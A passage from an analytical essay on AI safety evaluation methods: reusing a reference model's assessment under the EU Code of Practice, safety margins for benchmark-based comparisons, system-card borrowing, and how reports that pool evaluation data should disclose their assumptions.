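2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. The signatory may disregard small increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
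3. No known difference in design, capabilities, tendencies or safeguards would be likely to increase the risk materially.

*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by FAR.AI, illustrates the clause with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. If a developer can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the smaller two, the assessment of Opus can cover them too. This use is sensible because the smaller models are probably weaker at everything.

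The statistical assumption is that AI models with equal benchmark scores are exchangeable in the dangerous capability and differ very little in it. The assumption that they differ very little is the more doubtful. For example, Mythos 5 built more complete exploits than Opus 5, although their general index scores were almost identical. A developer who used Opus 5 as the reference for Mythos 5 could have missed this difference unless the benchmarks included exploit-building.

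Under the code, signatories must allow for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", and the methods described earlier can estimate how wide it should be. Suppose benchmarks predict each AI model's hacking rate with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10 points. If a new model and a reference model have equal benchmark scores, the difference between their hacking rates then has a standard deviation of about 14 points (10 × √2). The new model's rate would be at least 15 points higher than the reference model's about 14% of the time. To keep the new model's chance of crossing the threshold near 5%, the reference model's rate would have to be about 23 points below the threshold.

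The code appears to rule out long chains of comparisons, in which small increases could add up. A newer AI model can serve as a reference only after a full assessment, so one that skipped parts of the assessment shouldn't qualify. However, a model that qualifies as similarly safe does not need independent external evaluation of that risk. If it was wrongly judged similarly safe, there may be less evidence to reveal the mistake.

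OpenAI's system cards show similar borrowing. In October 2026 the company reported on GPT-6.1 Terra in an *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card*, which has new sections on jailbreaks, prompt injection and hallucinations, among other topics. For anything an addendum doesn't retest, readers have to assume that the earlier results still apply. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, from December 2025, describes the approach to safeguards for GPT-5.2 as largely the same as for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Here readers also have to assume that safeguards that worked on earlier AI models will work on a more capable one.

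OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers two AI models, Astra and Sol, and assesses biological, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities separately. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026), both models received a "Critical" rating for cybersecurity and "High" for biology and chemistry, but only Astra reached "High" for self-improvement. Using one model as the reference for the other would have given the right rating in the first two areas and possibly the wrong one for self-improvement. Ratings are too coarse to show how far apart the two models' capabilities are. Still, the difference in self-improvement ratings is a good reason to justify the comparison separately for each capability, as the EU code requires for each risk.

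### What a report should show

A report that uses pooling should give readers enough information to undo the pooling. For each domain, it should give the raw count, the number of runs per task, and the pooled and unpooled estimates side by side, with their intervals and exceedance probabilities. It should list every AI model, benchmark and domain that the analysis borrowed information from, including the version and set-up tested. It should also state the prior on τ, the own-data weight, the stopping rule and the value of L used in any decision.

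The most useful addition is the result under weaker and stronger borrowing. This table shows these results for web attacks, using the normal approximation with the mean held at 45%. The last column shows what the evaluator would have concluded from a perfect score.

| Between-domain spread τ, in points | Estimate | Chance of exceeding 75% | Chance if the AI model had solved all 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
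| 5 | 49% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 58% | 2% | 7% |
| 15 | 65% | 17% | 45% |
| 20 (estimated from the data) | 70% | 35% | 71% |
| 30 | 76% | 54% | 87% |
| No pooling | 83% | 72% | 96% |

If L is 4, the evaluator should act when τ is above about 16 points. The data from the five domains are compatible with a τ anywhere from about 4 to 50 points, so they don't settle the decision on their own. The report should say so and explain why the evaluator considers a spread above 16 points more plausible, for example because earlier AI models' success rates varied that much between domains. It could also include the version from the previous section in which a domain's estimate need not borrow from the others, which puts the chance for web attacks at just over half.

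A conclusion may rest on the prior if the pooled and unpooled estimates fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the own-data weight is low, or the prior strongly supported the conclusion before any testing. The clearest sign is that no possible result would have changed the conclusion. For example, with τ at 10 points and L at 4, the evaluator wouldn't have acted even if the AI model had solved every web-attack task.
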